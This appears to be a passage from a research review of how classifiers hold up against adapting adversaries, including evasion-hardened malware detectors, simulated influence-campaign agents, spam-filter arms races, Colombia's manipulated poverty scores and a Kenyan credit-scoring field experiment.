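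These rounds settled, unlike those in the 2004 experiment. One likely reason is that the malware detector's training data included every earlier attack. The 2004 learner built each new model from only the latest round, so the spammer could reuse old disguises.

The test sets were small. The percentages imply about 50 malicious files per family, so the 1.89% for Strab is a single file. A detector that misses 5% of altered files would still catch all 50 about 8% of the time, so a result of 0% does not show that the detector is immune. Jurečková and colleagues also report that repeated retraining raised the average number of queries needed for a successful attack on Strab about 100-fold, from 31 to 3,118, but the second figure appears to come from the same single file.

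In the final test, Jurečková and colleagues attacked the finished detector with the same program it had trained against, and did not try a different one. The program generated new attacks on new files, which are harder to withstand than a replay of old attacks. They describe the outcome as an approximate Nash equilibrium, which would mean that the attacker could gain almost nothing from any change available to it. The experiment shows only that one search method stopped finding changes that helped the attacker. They also chose the three malware families because the attack program was known to do well on them, so the evasion rates for ordinary detectors may be higher than they would be for most malware.

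### Attacks that the detector has not trained on

Li, Akil and Bertino (2026), in *Can Drift-Adaptive Malware Detectors Be Made Robust?*, tested detectors against a different attack. They started with a detector that is updated monthly to keep up with new malware, and used Windows malware from March to December 2024. In each round, the detector was trained on older files plus 500 labelled samples from one month, then tested on malware from the next month that had been altered to evade detection.

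The experiments used two simulated attackers. The first knew everything about the detector and made small changes directly to the numbers that represent a file, without checking that a working program could produce those numbers. The second saw only the detector's scores and altered real files in ways that kept them running. With no defence, the first attack succeeded every time and the second succeeded 13% of the time.

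Training a detector against one of the attacks protected it well against that attack but not against the other. The average success rate of a weak numerical attack fell to between 2% and 5% against the better defences, and the success rate of the file-altering attack fell to 5%. Detectors trained on altered files failed against the numerical attack every time, as did the undefended detector. Detectors trained on the numerical attack had no consistent advantage over the undefended detector against altered files, and at two of the three alarm thresholds nearly all of them did about as badly or worse.

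The second failure matters more in practice. Real attackers have to send files that work, so a weakness to purely numerical changes may be hard to exploit. But hardening a detector against such changes, as is common for image classifiers, may give no protection against the files that attackers can send.

Protection also weakened against a stronger version of the same attack. Li and colleagues trained some detectors against small numerical changes and tested them against changes four times as large. At one threshold, the stronger attack succeeded 70% of the time against the best of these detectors, compared with 9% against a similar detector trained on the larger changes.

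All these rates apply only to malware that every detector in the comparison had caught before the attack (54 to 541 files per test), so they describe the malware that was easiest to detect. The rates also depend as much on the detector as on the attack. The file-altering attack succeeded only 13% of the time here, but more than 90% of the time when Li and colleagues ran it against another published detector as a check.

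Training against one attacker sometimes protects against another. *REPLICANT* (2026) trained malware detectors against an attacker that learns a general policy for altering files. The detectors also withstood an attacker they had not trained on, which searches for the best alterations to each file separately. *REPLICANT* attributes this to the variety of attacks that the first attacker produced while it was learning. The training lowered the detectors' initial performance but made most of them slightly better at handling malware that had begun to drift.

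*Phantomware* (2026), by contrast, concludes that training on more diverse attacks does not make a classifier robust against the broader and possibly unknown range of future malware. The two findings may be compatible. Varied training may help against a new way of searching for alterations but not much against a new generation of malware, which is a larger change.

### Simulated influence campaigns

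In *Co-Evolving Behavioral Agents and Detectors for Adaptive Information Operations*, Tian and Rizoiu (2026) tested detectors in several of these ways at once. They studied 20 state-backed influence campaigns, in which a government runs social media accounts that pose as ordinary users. Twitter had exposed the campaigns between 2018 and 2021. They used 12 for training and held out 8, including some by actors absent from the training data.

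The simulated attackers were programs, called agents, that ran accounts. Each agent chose whether to write its next post or repost something, when to post, and what emotion to express. A language model supplied the text. The detector processed an account's posts in order and decided after each one whether to flag the account, clear it or keep monitoring it.

All the agents began by copying the posting habits of the archived accounts. Some then practised attracting reactions, others practised evading a separate detector, and the rest did neither. Agents from each of these three starting points then trained in turn with a new detector, aiming to evade it, attract reactions, or both. With one agent that never adapted, this made ten pairs of agents and detectors. Tian and Rizoiu ranked the ten agents by how hard they were to catch and trained a final detector against them, from easiest to hardest.

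#### Familiar agents and new ones

A detector trained only on the 12 archived campaigns missed 43% of the adaptive agents' accounts. The final detector missed 15%, with a similar rate of false alarms (10% compared with 12%). Training on the same agents in random order gave a miss rate of 22%, so the order helped too. However, the final detector had trained against the same agents used in this test, so the test included new posts but no new strategies.

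The scores below show how well detectors trained with only one type of agent perform against a new strategy. They are F1 scores (the F-measure described earlier), averaged over campaign accounts and ordinary accounts. Guessing would score about 0.5.

| Detector trained on | Agents that only copied habits at first | Agents that first practised attracting reactions | Agents that first practised evasion |
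|---|---|---|---|
| Archived campaigns only | 0.47 | 0.65 | 0.28 |
| Agents that only copied habits at first | 0.75 | 0.67 | 0.31 |
| Agents that first practised attracting reactions | 0.61 | 0.86 | 0.44 |
| Agents that first practised evasion | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| All ten agents, easiest first | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.78 |

The detector in the second row scored 0.75 against the type of agent it had trained with. It scored only 0.31 against agents trained in evasion, hardly better than a detector trained without adaptive agents. Training with one type of agent usually gave some protection against the others, but much less than training with those types directly. The final detector did well against all three types, but it had trained with all three.

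Tian and Rizoiu therefore also trained new agents to evade a fixed copy of each finished detector. After 100 rounds of training, the new agents got past the final detector in 18% to 23% of cases, depending on their starting point, compared with 12% to 16% for the original agents in the same experiment. New agents had a success rate of 52% to 81% against the detector trained only on archives.

This is a stronger test than the first, because the new agents learned their strategies against the final detector. They still had the same three starting points and the same choices of emotion, timing and type of post as the agents in training, so the test does not cover an operator who did something else, such as coordinating many accounts in a new way. The agents also had only 100 rounds, and the experiment does not establish what they would have achieved with more.

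#### What evasion costs the operator

An operator also wants people to see and share the posts, which can conflict with evading detection. Agents trained only to attract reactions became easier to catch, and a fixed detector's performance rose from 0.73 to 0.92 during their training. The agents had learned to repost emotional material in quick succession, as many of the archived accounts were doing when Twitter caught them.

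Agents trained only to evade detection were harder to catch than agents trained to attract reactions as well, but their posts drew fewer predicted reactions. The lost reactions are a manipulation cost, like the spammer's lost sales. Here the researchers measured the cost in the simulation rather than choosing its value. It still depends on a model's predictions, since no real users saw the posts.

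Tian and Rizoiu also checked how realistic the agents were. Agents that started from copied habits were normally penalized for departing from them. Without the penalty, they evaded detection 5 to 8 percentage points more often, but their similarity to real campaign accounts fell from 0.71 to 0.42. As in Benfield and colleagues' work on spam, an unrestricted adversary is harder to catch partly because it stops behaving like a real adversary.

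#### Real campaigns by unseen actors

Tian and Rizoiu tested the detectors on held-out campaigns of real accounts whose operators had no connection with the simulated agents. On actors that were not in the training data, the final detector had an F1 of 0.81, compared with 0.62 for the detector trained only on archives. The improvement was largest where the archive-only detector was weakest. With both set to flag 10% of ordinary accounts, the archive-only detector caught 42% of the accounts in a campaign by Russian military intelligence, and the final detector caught 73%.

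This is the best evidence in the study that training against simulated adversaries helps outside the simulation. But IOHunter, a published detector that uses connections between accounts, scored 0.79 on the same unseen actors without training against adaptive agents. The difference of 0.02 between the two scores is smaller than the variation between training runs.

The archives also show that a detector can lose much of its accuracy when nobody is responding to it. Tian and Rizoiu trained three standard detectors on one state actor and tested them on another. Their average F1 fell from between 0.84 and 0.92 on the original actor to between 0.52 and 0.55 on the new one, which is close to guessing. The operators may have been trying to avoid Twitter's own checks, but they cannot have been adapting to detectors that researchers built years later. If a platform's detector did this badly on a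 new campaign, the drop alone would not show that the operators had learned to evade it.

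## Tests on real data in date order

Tests on real data in date order don't need a simulated adversary, because real spammers and malware authors wrote the inputs. But researchers can't control what changed between the older training data and the newer test data, so although they can easily measure a fall in accuracy, it is hard to tell why it happened.

### Why random splits overstate accuracy

Malware comes in families of closely related programs. If researchers shuffle several years of malware and split it at random, most families in the test set will also have members in the training set, which makes them easier to detect. After deployment, a detector also faces new families that had no members in its training set.

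*TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2018) measured the effect on 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malware. It tested two published detectors. Drebin uses features such as the permissions an app requests, and MaMaDroid uses the pattern of calls between an app's functions. The scores are F1 scores for malware.

| Training and test data | Drebin | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
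| Random split (ten-fold cross-validation) | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Trained on newer apps, tested on older ones | 0.76 | 0.49 |
| Malware and harmless apps from different periods | 0.77 | 0.65 |
| Trained on 2014, tested on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Only the test in the last row resembles real use. Tests on older apps are easier to pass because a detector trained on one variant of a malware family will probably recognize earlier variants. In the third row, the detector can learn to tell old apps from new ones instead of malware from harmless apps. For example, if all the malware in the data predates a new Android function, any app in the data that uses the function must be harmless.

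### Rules for a fair test

Pendlebury and colleagues set three rules:

1. Every training app must be older than every test app.
2. Within each test period, the malware and the harmless apps must come from the same dates.
3. The test data must contain a realistic share of malware, which they estimate at about 10% for Android.

The third rule matters because F1 depends on the proportion of malware among the apps tested. Suppose a detector catches 80% of malware and wrongly flags 5% of harmless apps. Among 1,000 apps with 10% malware, it catches 80 malicious apps and flags 45 harmless ones, for an F1 of 0.71. If 90% of the apps are malware, it catches 720 and flags 5 harmless ones, and its F1 rises to 0.89 although the detector is the same.

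An unrealistic proportion of malware can even hide the effect of time. With 90% malware in both training and testing, MaMaDroid scored 0.97 on a random split and 0.96 in date order. A detector that flagged every app would have scored 0.95. The rule applies only to test data. A learner may still train on extra malware to catch more of it, though this also causes more false positives.

To compare detectors over time, Pendlebury and colleagues calculate a score for each month and summarize the scores as the "area under time":

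AUT = [1/(*N* − 1)] Σ [*f*(*k*) + *f*(*k* + 1)]/2, summed over *k* from 1 to *N* − 1,

where *f*(*k*) is the score in month *k* and *N* is the number of months. Monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7 and 0.5 give an AUT of 0.7. Over 24 months, the AUT for F1 was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. MaMaDroid had the highest score of the three in the original papers, at up to 0.99. A single number also hides the shape of the decline. Drebin did better than the neural network for the first few months, so a learner who retrains often might still prefer it.

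The decline varies between types of malware. In a longer paper also called *TESSERACT*, Kan, McFadden and colleagues (2024) repeated the Android tests on 259,230 apps from five years and again found large losses. They also studied malicious Windows programs and PDF files, where they describe drift as less pronounced.

#### Choosing dates and labels

The first two rules assume that the dates are right. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, note that researchers seldom know when a piece of malware was created, so they use modification or collection dates instead. *Beyond the TESSERACT* (2025) compares apps' creation dates with the dates they reached a market. Republished malware keeps its old creation date even though scanners encounter it now, so upload dates are closer to what a scanner faces.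 The choice of date also affects which apps are in the dataset, because researchers select apps by date.

Test results also depend on how apps are labeled. Researchers commonly label an app as malware if enough antivirus programs flag it. Pendlebury and colleagues required at least four flags, counted apps with none as harmless, and left out the roughly 13% in between. Excluding these apps can remove the hardest cases. In the *REPLICANT* experiments on newer Android apps, detectors misclassified 63.8% of 2022 malware when the label required at least two flags and 46.9% when it required four.

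Researchers can also keep a separate period for tuning, so that they do not choose the settings that happen to work best on the test data. *More Is Never Less* (2026) trains Android detectors on apps from 2021, uses the first half of 2022 for validation, and reports results only for July 2022 to December 2024.

### Game-based spam filters on later email

In 2011, Brückner and Scheffer tested their Stackelberg filters on four email collections in date order. One came from an email provider (2007 to 2010), one combined public mailing lists with spam from the same period (1999 to 2006), and one contained their own mail and newsletters (2005 to 2010). The fourth, TREC 2007, was a public test collection covering about three months. Each collection had between about 75,000 and 170,000 messages.

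For each collection, they set aside the 4,000 oldest messages for training and divided the later mail into 20 consecutive blocks. They trained each type of filter 20 times, each time on 200 spam and 200 genuine messages drawn from the 4,000. They compared the filters' average F-measures on each block, which gave 80 comparisons for each pair of filters. A filter won a comparison if its score was higher by a statistically significant margin.

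| Opponent | Stackelberg filter with logistic loss | Nash filter |
|---|---|---|
| Support vector machine | 69 wins, 6 losses | 72 wins, 0 losses |
| Logistic regression | 57 wins, 5 losses | 72 wins, 0 losses |
| Stackelberg filter with worst-case loss | 48 wins, 9 losses | 57 wins, 2 losses |
| Stackelberg filter with linear loss | 23 wins, 10 losses | 33 wins, 17 losses |

The Stackelberg filter with logistic loss beat the Nash filter in 16 comparisons and lost in 14, and the other 50 showed no significant difference. Brückner and Scheffer emphasize that their Stackelberg filter won more often than it lost against every rival. But the Nash filter had the better record against both ordinary methods, even though its model assumes that spammers cannot see the filter. The results support taking an adversary into account, but they don't show which order of moves is more realistic.

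The win counts also look more conclusive than they are. The same trained filters classified all 20 blocks in a collection, so the blocks are not independent tests. A win can also reflect a very small difference.

Part of the game-based filters' advantage may come from learning better from little data. Brückner and Scheffer varied the number of training messages from the email provider between 50 and 3,200, and the gap between the game-based filters and the ordinary ones shrank as the number grew. A large provider has far more labelled mail than that. But small training sets can't easily explain the whole advantage, because the filters for TREC 2007 also trained on 400 messages, and most methods performed about equally well there. Brückner and Scheffer think the TREC mail covered too short a period, and so changed too little, for the game-based filters to gain much.

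### Later spam and fake reviews

Benfield and colleagues tested their pessimistic bilevel model over much longer periods. One dataset contained 68,338 emails from 1993 to 2007, and the other contained about 3.2 million genuine and fake Amazon reviews of phones and accessories from 1998 to 2014. They trained on the earliest 2,000 items in each dataset and tested on the rest year by year. Their measure, P4, is high only if a classifier performs well on both classes, so a filter cannot score well by labeling every email spam.

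Ordinary logistic regression got steadily worse on the email. On the reviews, it started badly in 2004, recovered, and then declined more slowly. The bilevel classifier was generally worse than logistic regression on email up to 2001, and never better, but it did better in later years. On reviews, it matched or trailed logistic regression in 2004 and 2005 and was consistently better afterwards. Benfield and colleagues expected the early losses, because the generated spam and reviews they had added to the training data did not yet resemble what people were sending.

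The comparison with Brückner and Scheffer's model is less clear. On email, the newer model did better in every year from 2003, but only "for at least one" of seven settings for the amount of generated data. On reviews, Brückner and Scheffer's model beat all seven settings from 2004 to 2006. At least one setting matched or beat it in each year from 2007, and all seven did from 2012 to 2014. A learner has to choose a setting before seeing future mail, so the best of the seven results overstates the accuracy a learner could have achieved. The overstatement may be modest, since small amounts of generated data usually worked best.

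Both studies left their classifiers unchanged for years, which few learners would do. Berruz Chungata and colleagues compared this with regular retraining in 80 experiments on malware classification, using four types of model and 20 combinations of malware families. They also tried retraining only when a statistical test showed that the incoming data had changed. This required far fewer retrainings than retraining at every interval and was only slightly less accurate, while being much more accurate than never retraining. The curve for a classifier that is never retrained therefore shows how quickly old training data become less useful, and a classifier that is retrained should lose less accuracy.

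### Android malware from 2013 to 2025

The longest of these tests comes from *LAMDA*, by Haque, Hossain and colleagues (2025). Their dataset has just over a million Android apps from 2013 to 2025, except 2015, and about 37% of them are malware. They trained four standard types of classifier on apps from 2013 and 2014, and held out the last month of each year to measure performance within the training period. The results below are for LightGBM, which combines many decision trees and had the highest score in the training period.

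| | Held-out months, 2013–2014 | 2016–2017 | 2018–2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| F1 | 0.97 | 0.59 | 0.47 |
| Malware missed | 1.7% | 50.5% | 64.1% |
| Harmless apps flagged | 2.7% | 1.9% | 1.3% |

The false-positive rate stayed low throughout, so the decline came almost entirely from missed malware. Haque and colleagues suggest that harmless apps behave more consistently over time than malware does. This kind of failure is hard for an operator to notice, because developers complain when a scanner blocks their apps, but unnoticed malware draws no complaints.

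F1 declined unevenly, falling sharply from 2016 to 2017, recovering in 2019 to 2022, and falling sharply again from 2023 to 2024. The mix of apps may explain some of this. Haque and colleagues aimed for equal numbers of malicious and harmless apps, contrary to the third rule above, but could not find enough malware for 2017 or for 2023 to 2025. F1 falls when malware is scarcer, even if the detector catches the same share of it, and both sharp falls ended in a year with a shortage. The share of malware missed does not depend on the mix in this way, so its rise from 1.7% to 64.1% must have another cause.

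The same types of classifier declined less on an older Android dataset called API Graph. After training on apps from 2012, LightGBM scored 0.86 on apps from 2013, 0.67 on those from 2014 and an average of 0.68 on those from 2015 to 2018. A learner therefore can't apply the rate of decay from one dataset to another.

### What a falling curve measures

As with the influence-campaign detectors, researchers trained these classifiers only after collecting the inputs, so the people who wrote the inputs could not have been responding to the classifiers. The curves therefore do not show adversaries learning to evade them.

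The archives contain adversaries' responses to the filters and scanners in use at the time. If those resembled the tested classifier, the responses may have made it less accurate too. These responses are mixed with other changes, such as new products, new versions of Android and new kinds of crime. The decline in accuracy in an archive test can therefore overstate the effect of adversaries' responses to classifiers, because part of it would have happened anyway. It can also understate the accuracy a deployed classifier would lose, because no adversary was trying to evade the one being tested.

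Even malware can change for reasons other than evading detection. Berruz Chungata and colleagues note that attackers also modify it to add functions, and a single new version can do both. *ADAPT* (2025) attributes drift to changes in both malware and harmless software, but mainly to malware. In the *LAMDA* data, only ten malware families appeared in every year up to 2024, and most of the ten had fairly stable features. Much of the later malware therefore came from families that the classifiers had never seen. Attackers may have started some of these families to escape detection and others because they had found a new way to make money.

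Benfield and colleagues suggest that logistic regression's performance declined more slowly on reviews than on email because fake reviewers made weaker attempts to adapt. But the language of phone reviews may also have changed less than the language of email, and we cannot separate the two explanations with these data.

### Updating and hardening

Li and colleagues point out that designers of detectors that adapt to drift have usually tested them only on unaltered malware. The *REPLICANT* study (August 2026) measured both accuracy over time and resistance to attack. It used seven types of Android detector, trained on apps from 2021 or 2022 and tested on later apps.

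The researchers compared detectors left unchanged with detectors that were updated each month on 400 newly labelled apps, hardened by training on simulated attacks, or both. In the combined method, each monthly update also included simulated attacks based on that month's malware. F1 over time is the area-under-time measure. The last two columns show how often simulated attacks succeeded.

| Treatment | F1 over time | Attacker with full access | Attacker who sees only verdicts |
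|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.27 | 99.9% | 93.9% |
| Monthly updates | 0.50 | 98.2% | 88.5% |
| Hardening | 0.30 | 0.1% | 0.4% |
| Hardening, then ordinary updates | 0.48 | 19.4% | 20.6% |
| Combined method | 0.49 | 0.6% | 0.8% |

Updating and hardening solved largely separate problems. Monthly updates raised F1 by 0.23 but left the detectors almost as easy to attack as before. Hardening stopped nearly all the simulated attacks but raised F1 by only 0.03. Ordinary updates to a hardened detector removed part of its resistance to attack, while the combined method preserved that resistance. The combined method handled drift only about as well as ordinary updating did, and its F1 of 0.49 was far below the 0.80 that untreated detectors averaged in their first month of testing.

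If most of the decline in F1 had come from evasion of the simulated kind, hardening should have recovered more of it. This is some evidence that other changes mattered more in these data. But real malware authors may evade detectors in ways the simulation left out, and the *REPLICANT* paper describes drift in malware as partly intertwined with evasion. The experiment therefore compares the two defences more successfully than it separates the effects of evasion from those of other changes.

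Another reason the success rates in the table are low is that the attackers learned their strategy during the original training period and did not revise it as the detectors changed. In a separate test, attackers could retrain against the hardened detectors and gradually gained more kinds of modification. Their success rate rose from 8.7%, when they had only the modifications used in hardening, to 91.3%, when they had twice as many.

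Drift can also raise the evasion rate when attackers have not improved, so a company with an ageing detector might wrongly conclude that attackers have become more skilful. Against detectors without updates or hardening, the attacker who sees only verdicts evaded detection with 70.0% of malware from the year of training. The rate rose to 78.7%, 89.4% and 95.4% for malware from one, two and three years later. These rates exclude malware that the detectors missed even without an attack.

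### Designs that could isolate adaptation

To isolate adaptation, researchers could compare two similar email services that both use filter A. One switches to a new filter, B, while the other keeps A. The second service also runs B silently on copies of its mail, without acting on the verdicts. In this invented example, the figures are the share of spam that B misses:

| | At the switch | Six months later |
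|---|---|---|
| Service that switched to B | 5% | 20% |
| Service that kept A | 5% | 12% |

B's miss rate rose by 15 percentage points at the service where spammers faced it and by 7 points at the service where they never did, so the 8-point difference is an estimate of adaptation to B. The estimate assumes that spam at the two services would otherwise have changed in the same way. It is too low if spammers rewrite their messages to get past B and send the new versions to both services, because the miss rate then rises at both. Both services also need reliable labels for the spam that B misses.

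To measure the effect of disclosure, a lender could similarly use the same scoring rule in all its branches, publish it in only some of them, chosen at random, and compare how applicants' features change. A learner with only one service or branch could alternate between two classifiers and compare matched periods, such as the same season in different years. This is less reliable than random assignment, because something else may change at the same time as the classifier.

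*Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* (2022) identifies conditions under which one can learn the causal effect of predictions from data without randomising the classifier. However, its model covers predictions that change outcomes, whereas a spammer changes the features that the filter uses.

CheckerBoard, a method from Gower-Winter and colleagues, applies alternation within a single stream of data by swapping arbitrary verdicts between bands of inputs. Gower-Winter and colleagues knew of no real dataset in which researchers had established that a classifier caused the drift, so they added artificial responses to three existing datasets. The method worked well on the water quality and loan data. It never detected the responses in the credit card data, where only 0.17% of payments were fraudulent, although fraud is one of the main uses for such a test. A group of inputs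 that drifts from one band to another during a trial can also cause a false alarm or hide a real response.

Once inputs have fully adjusted to a classifier, they stop changing in response to it, and Gower-Winter and colleagues found that their method then detects little. A provider that starts measuring years after introducing a filter might find no adaptation, even if spammers rewrote all their messages in the first month.

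## How real people respond to deployed classifiers

Records that begin before a classifier could detect a tactic can show how people responded once it could. Email has such records because Bruce Guenter has been archiving spam since 1998. He collects it with spam traps, addresses that exist only to receive spam.

### Spam tactics before and after detection

Most studies of these records use SpamAssassin, an open-source filter with several hundred rules. Each rule detects one technique, such as a misspelling of "Viagra". Every match adds points to a message's score, and the filter blocks the message if the total passes a threshold. Researchers can run the rules on dated spam to measure how common each technique was each month.

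*Observed Trends in Spam Construction Techniques* (Pu and Webb, 2006) tracked how the share of spam using each technique changed over time. It classified a technique as extinct if its share fell to zero or nearly zero, co-existent if its share held up until the end of the study, and complex if it fluctuated a lot or combined several trends. *Spam Construction Trends*, by Irwin and Friedman, repeated the analysis on 169,274 messages from two South African sources, dating from 2003 to 2007.

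| Share of techniques | Pu and Webb | Replication |
|---|---|---|
| Extinct | 48% | 51% |
| Co-existent | 13% | 31% |
| Complex | 39% | 18% |

Both studies classified about half of the techniques as extinct, but this agreement is weaker than it looks. Pu and Webb did not publish their exact criteria, so Irwin and Friedman wrote their own, which also counted a technique as extinct if it was rarely present at all. Each study also used only one version of the filter, so neither could compare a technique's popularity before and after the filter learned to detect it.

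In 2010, Guerra, Guedes and colleagues, in *Exploring the Spam Arms Race to Characterize Spam Evolution*, made that comparison. They ran six SpamAssassin releases, dating from 2002 to 2009, on 2.2 million messages from Guenter's archive. Most techniques became less common after a release that could detect them, but some became more common. These are some of the clearest cases:

| Technique | Release that added the rule | Share of spam before | Share of spam after |
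|---|---|---|---|
| Invalid Outlook message ID | 2003 | 23% | 1% |
| Subject line in capitals | 2002 | 13% | 1% |
| Sender's address ends in numbers | 2002 | 19% | 6% |
| Illegal characters in the subject line | 2003 | 1% | 5% |
| Sending computer's name looks like a temporary internet address | 2004 | 1% | 7% |

Part of the difference may be that some techniques are harder to give up than others. A spammer can easily stop writing in capitals. But half of the ten surviving techniques that Guerra and colleagues list concern how the sending computer identifies itself, which may be harder to change for a spammer who sends mail through hijacked computers. A technique can also survive because it adds too few points to get a message blocked.

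### How quickly spammers change

Guerra and colleagues found that the new rules in every release except the latest matched less spam after the release date than before it. The January 2007 release detected more than 65% of the spam from 2006, the highest share of the six releases, but less than 30% of the spam from 2007. They conclude that spammers start to drop their old tactics as soon as a new release comes out.

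The figures may exaggerate how fast spammers react. Rule writers concentrate on techniques that are popular at the time, and some of these would have declined anyway. For example, spammers began using less hidden HTML code at the end of 2003, about six months before the SpamAssassin release that could detect it. Other filters may have caught it earlier, but that release can't have started the decline.

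The drop between 2006 and 2007 could also be due to a change in how the archive collected spam. Wang, Irani and Pu analysed 5.1 million messages from Guenter's archive in *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years*. They report that the archive's volume surged in 2006 because one trap had a wildcard address that attracted more and more spam, mostly duplicates. That trap was disabled after 2006, so the mix of spam in the archive may have changed in 2007 even if spammers did not change their methods.

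Spammers also change what they sell. Wang and colleagues sorted the messages into ten topics and found that business offers were the most common until 2004. Software, adult products, free products and medical products each led for a time after that, and by 2013 the most common topic was fake messages about the recipient's accounts. Much of this change was probably ordinary drift.

Other spam hardly changed. Guerra and colleagues grouped messages by which releases detected them. In the largest group, 41% of the archive, even the 2002 release caught more than half of the messages, and the two newest releases caught at least 97%. This group still made up about a fifth of all spam in 2010. Guerra and colleagues suggest that some spammers rely on old bulk-mail software or still believe that old techniques work. A 2004 study by Sullivan, which they cite, also concluded that spam evolves slowly.

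Models in which a single adversary best-responds to the current filter therefore describe only some spammers. A learner should also account for the others when it updates its filter, because dropping old rules can let old spam through again. The 2009 release of SpamAssassin removed 253 rules. In 2010, the 2007 release was the best at detecting a larger share of spam than before, and Guerra and colleagues think spammers may have been returning to a tactic that the newer release handled less well. The simulated spammer of 2004 similarly went back to its earlier words.

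### Colombia's poverty score

In the 1990s, Colombia began scoring families from 0 (poorest) to 100 to decide who could get social benefits. In cities, people with a score of 47 or less qualified for subsidised health insurance. Local officials ran the interviews and entered the answers into a program that calculated the score. Some time after July 1997, the government gave these officials the formula.

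Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, studied the scores of about 18 million people from 1994 to 2003. From 1998, far more people scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap grew over time. Ordinary household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose answers did not affect anyone's benefits, show no such gap when scored with the same formula. This makes a recession in 1999 an unlikely cause. Camacho and Conover also found that the formula does not naturally produce more scores just below 47, and that officials had not simply moved on to poorer neighbourhoods.

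An estimated three million people had their scores changed, in a country of about 40 million. The cost was around 7% of the health and social security budget.

Officials probably did most of the manipulation that Camacho and Conover identified, although the crowd just below 47 looks like the crowd at the lender's cutoff in the standard model of applicants. In one municipality, interviewers supposedly saw about 45,000 people from different neighbourhoods in a single day, and all of them scored 31. Their forms listed the same schooling, earnings, possessions and supervisor. Across the country, about 415,000 people had suspiciously similar answers, and 97% of them scored below the cutoff. In most cases the recorded score matched the answers, which suggests that whoever cheated usually changed the answers and let the program calculate a lower score.

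The officials' motives were partly political. The jump at 47 was larger where mayoral elections were closer, but only in the six months before an election. A politician weighed the risk of exposure against extra votes, not the applicant's costs and benefits. A score of 31 is also well below the cutoff of 47, whereas applicants in the standard model move only as far as the cutoff. One possible reason is that copying a set of answers takes the same effort whatever score it gives.

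The timing suggests that disclosing the formula made cheating easier, but disclosure was not the only change. In the early years, many people thought an interview was enough to qualify, and officials held more interviews around elections. People gradually learned that they also needed a low score, which would have made low scores more valuable to politicians even if the formula had not been disclosed.

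Colombia introduced a new questionnaire and a secret formula in 2003, but manipulation continued. Camacho and Conover cite later work that found individuals manipulating the new system. According to Karisma, a Colombian digital rights group, the government later changed the formula again and began checking people's answers against 34 public and private databases.

### When cover letters became cheap

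Generative AI has made written job applications easier to manipulate. Before language models, tailoring a cover letter to a specific job took time, so employers could treat a tailored letter as a sign that the applicant was able and interested. *Making Talk Cheap* (Galdin and Silbert, 2025) concludes that customised proposals on an online job platform worked as this kind of signal until language models disrupted it.

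Cui, Dias and Ye (2025), in *Signaling in the Age of AI*, studied what happened when Freelancer.com gave some of its workers an AI tool for writing cover letters. Workers with access sent letters that matched the job posts more closely. After the tool's introduction, the correlation between this match and employer callbacks fell by 52%. The drop was immediate, and it was larger among experienced employers. Employers relied more on workers' past jobs on the platform, which a language model can't easily change.

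The employers' old way of judging letters stopped working because good letters became easier to produce, and the employers then changed how they judged applicants. This differs from adaptation to a new classifier. The 52% figure probably combines two effects. More applicants sent well-matched letters, which made the letters less informative, and employers may have begun to ignore them. The larger fall among experienced employers suggests that the second effect mattered.

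Neither effect shows that employers ended up with worse workers. *Making Talk Cheap* notes that its descriptive evidence does not show how the abilities of hired workers changed, and that language models may also have affected the supply of and demand for work.

### A field experiment in Kenya

Lenders in Kenya use phone data to decide who gets a loan, and borrowers have learned which habits raise their credit limits. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, tested how people respond to such rules. Their app recorded how 1,557 volunteers used their phones and paid them weekly rewards.

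In some weeks, the app paid people to change one randomly chosen habit. A typical offer was 3 shillings for each text sent. Each US cent of payment produced about 25 extra texts a week, but raised the number of people called during working hours by only 0.5. Björkegren and colleagues used these responses to estimate the manipulation cost of each habit. They also found that manipulation was 2.5 times as easy for someone at the 90th percentile of ability to manipulate as for someone at the 10th.

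In other weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings to people whose phone use looked like that of a high earner. Some participants saw only this offer, while others also saw the formula and a calculator for working out their reward. The standard formula paid about 0.6 cents for each outgoing call and deducted 0.4 cents for each outgoing text.

| Average change in a week | Formula hidden | Formula shown |
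|---|---|---|
| Outgoing calls | −7 (standard error 10) | +12 (standard error 9) |
| Outgoing texts | +14 (standard error 16) | −16 (standard error 15) |

*Alternative Microfoundations for Strategic Classification* (2021) cites these results as evidence against the assumption that people best-respond, because people who could not see the formula often changed their habits in the wrong direction. It also argues that stable points in the standard model may exist only if every applicant is perfectly strategic.

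The results are too noisy to support much of a conclusion about rationality, because none of the four changes is clearly different from zero. A person who can't see the formula may also guess it wrongly and respond sensibly to that guess. When the formula was visible, people on average changed both habits in the rewarded direction. If they had responded to the deduction for texts as strongly as to the simple payments, they would have sent about 10 fewer texts, which is well within the margin of error.

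#### A rule that allows for manipulation

Björkegren and colleagues also tested a formula that took the estimated costs of manipulation into account. Because texts are easy to manipulate, this formula cut the deduction for each outgoing text from about 0.4 cents to 0.1 cents but kept most of the payment for calls. The table shows the typical prediction error (root mean squared error) in dollars. The average reward was about $3.

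| | Standard formula | Cost-aware formula |
|---|---|---|
| Income, formula hidden | 3.24 | 3.23 |
| Income, formula shown | 3.87 | 3.66 |
| All three targets, formula hidden | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| All three targets, formula shown | 4.93 | 4.31 |

Across the three targets (income, intelligence test score and overall phone activity), showing people the standard formula raised its error by 23%. The cost-aware formula, when shown, had an error only 8% above that of the hidden standard formula. The researchers estimate that transparency would raise a decision-maker's error by at most this much. However, the cost-aware formula's error was 13% higher when shown than when hidden. It also had a lower error than the standard formula when both were hidden, so about a third of its advantage after disclosure may be unrelated to disclosure.

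The samples were small, with 216 to 252 weekly observations for each figure in the last row. The formulas were also poor predictors. Even without manipulation, the three-habit formula explained less than 2% of the variation in income, so the income results show little about how much accuracy a good classifier would lose.

The theory did not reliably predict the size of the loss. Björkegren and colleagues expected the standard income formula to have an error of $4.66 after disclosure, but the error was $3.87. For all three targets together, they expected an error of $4.34, but it was $4.93.

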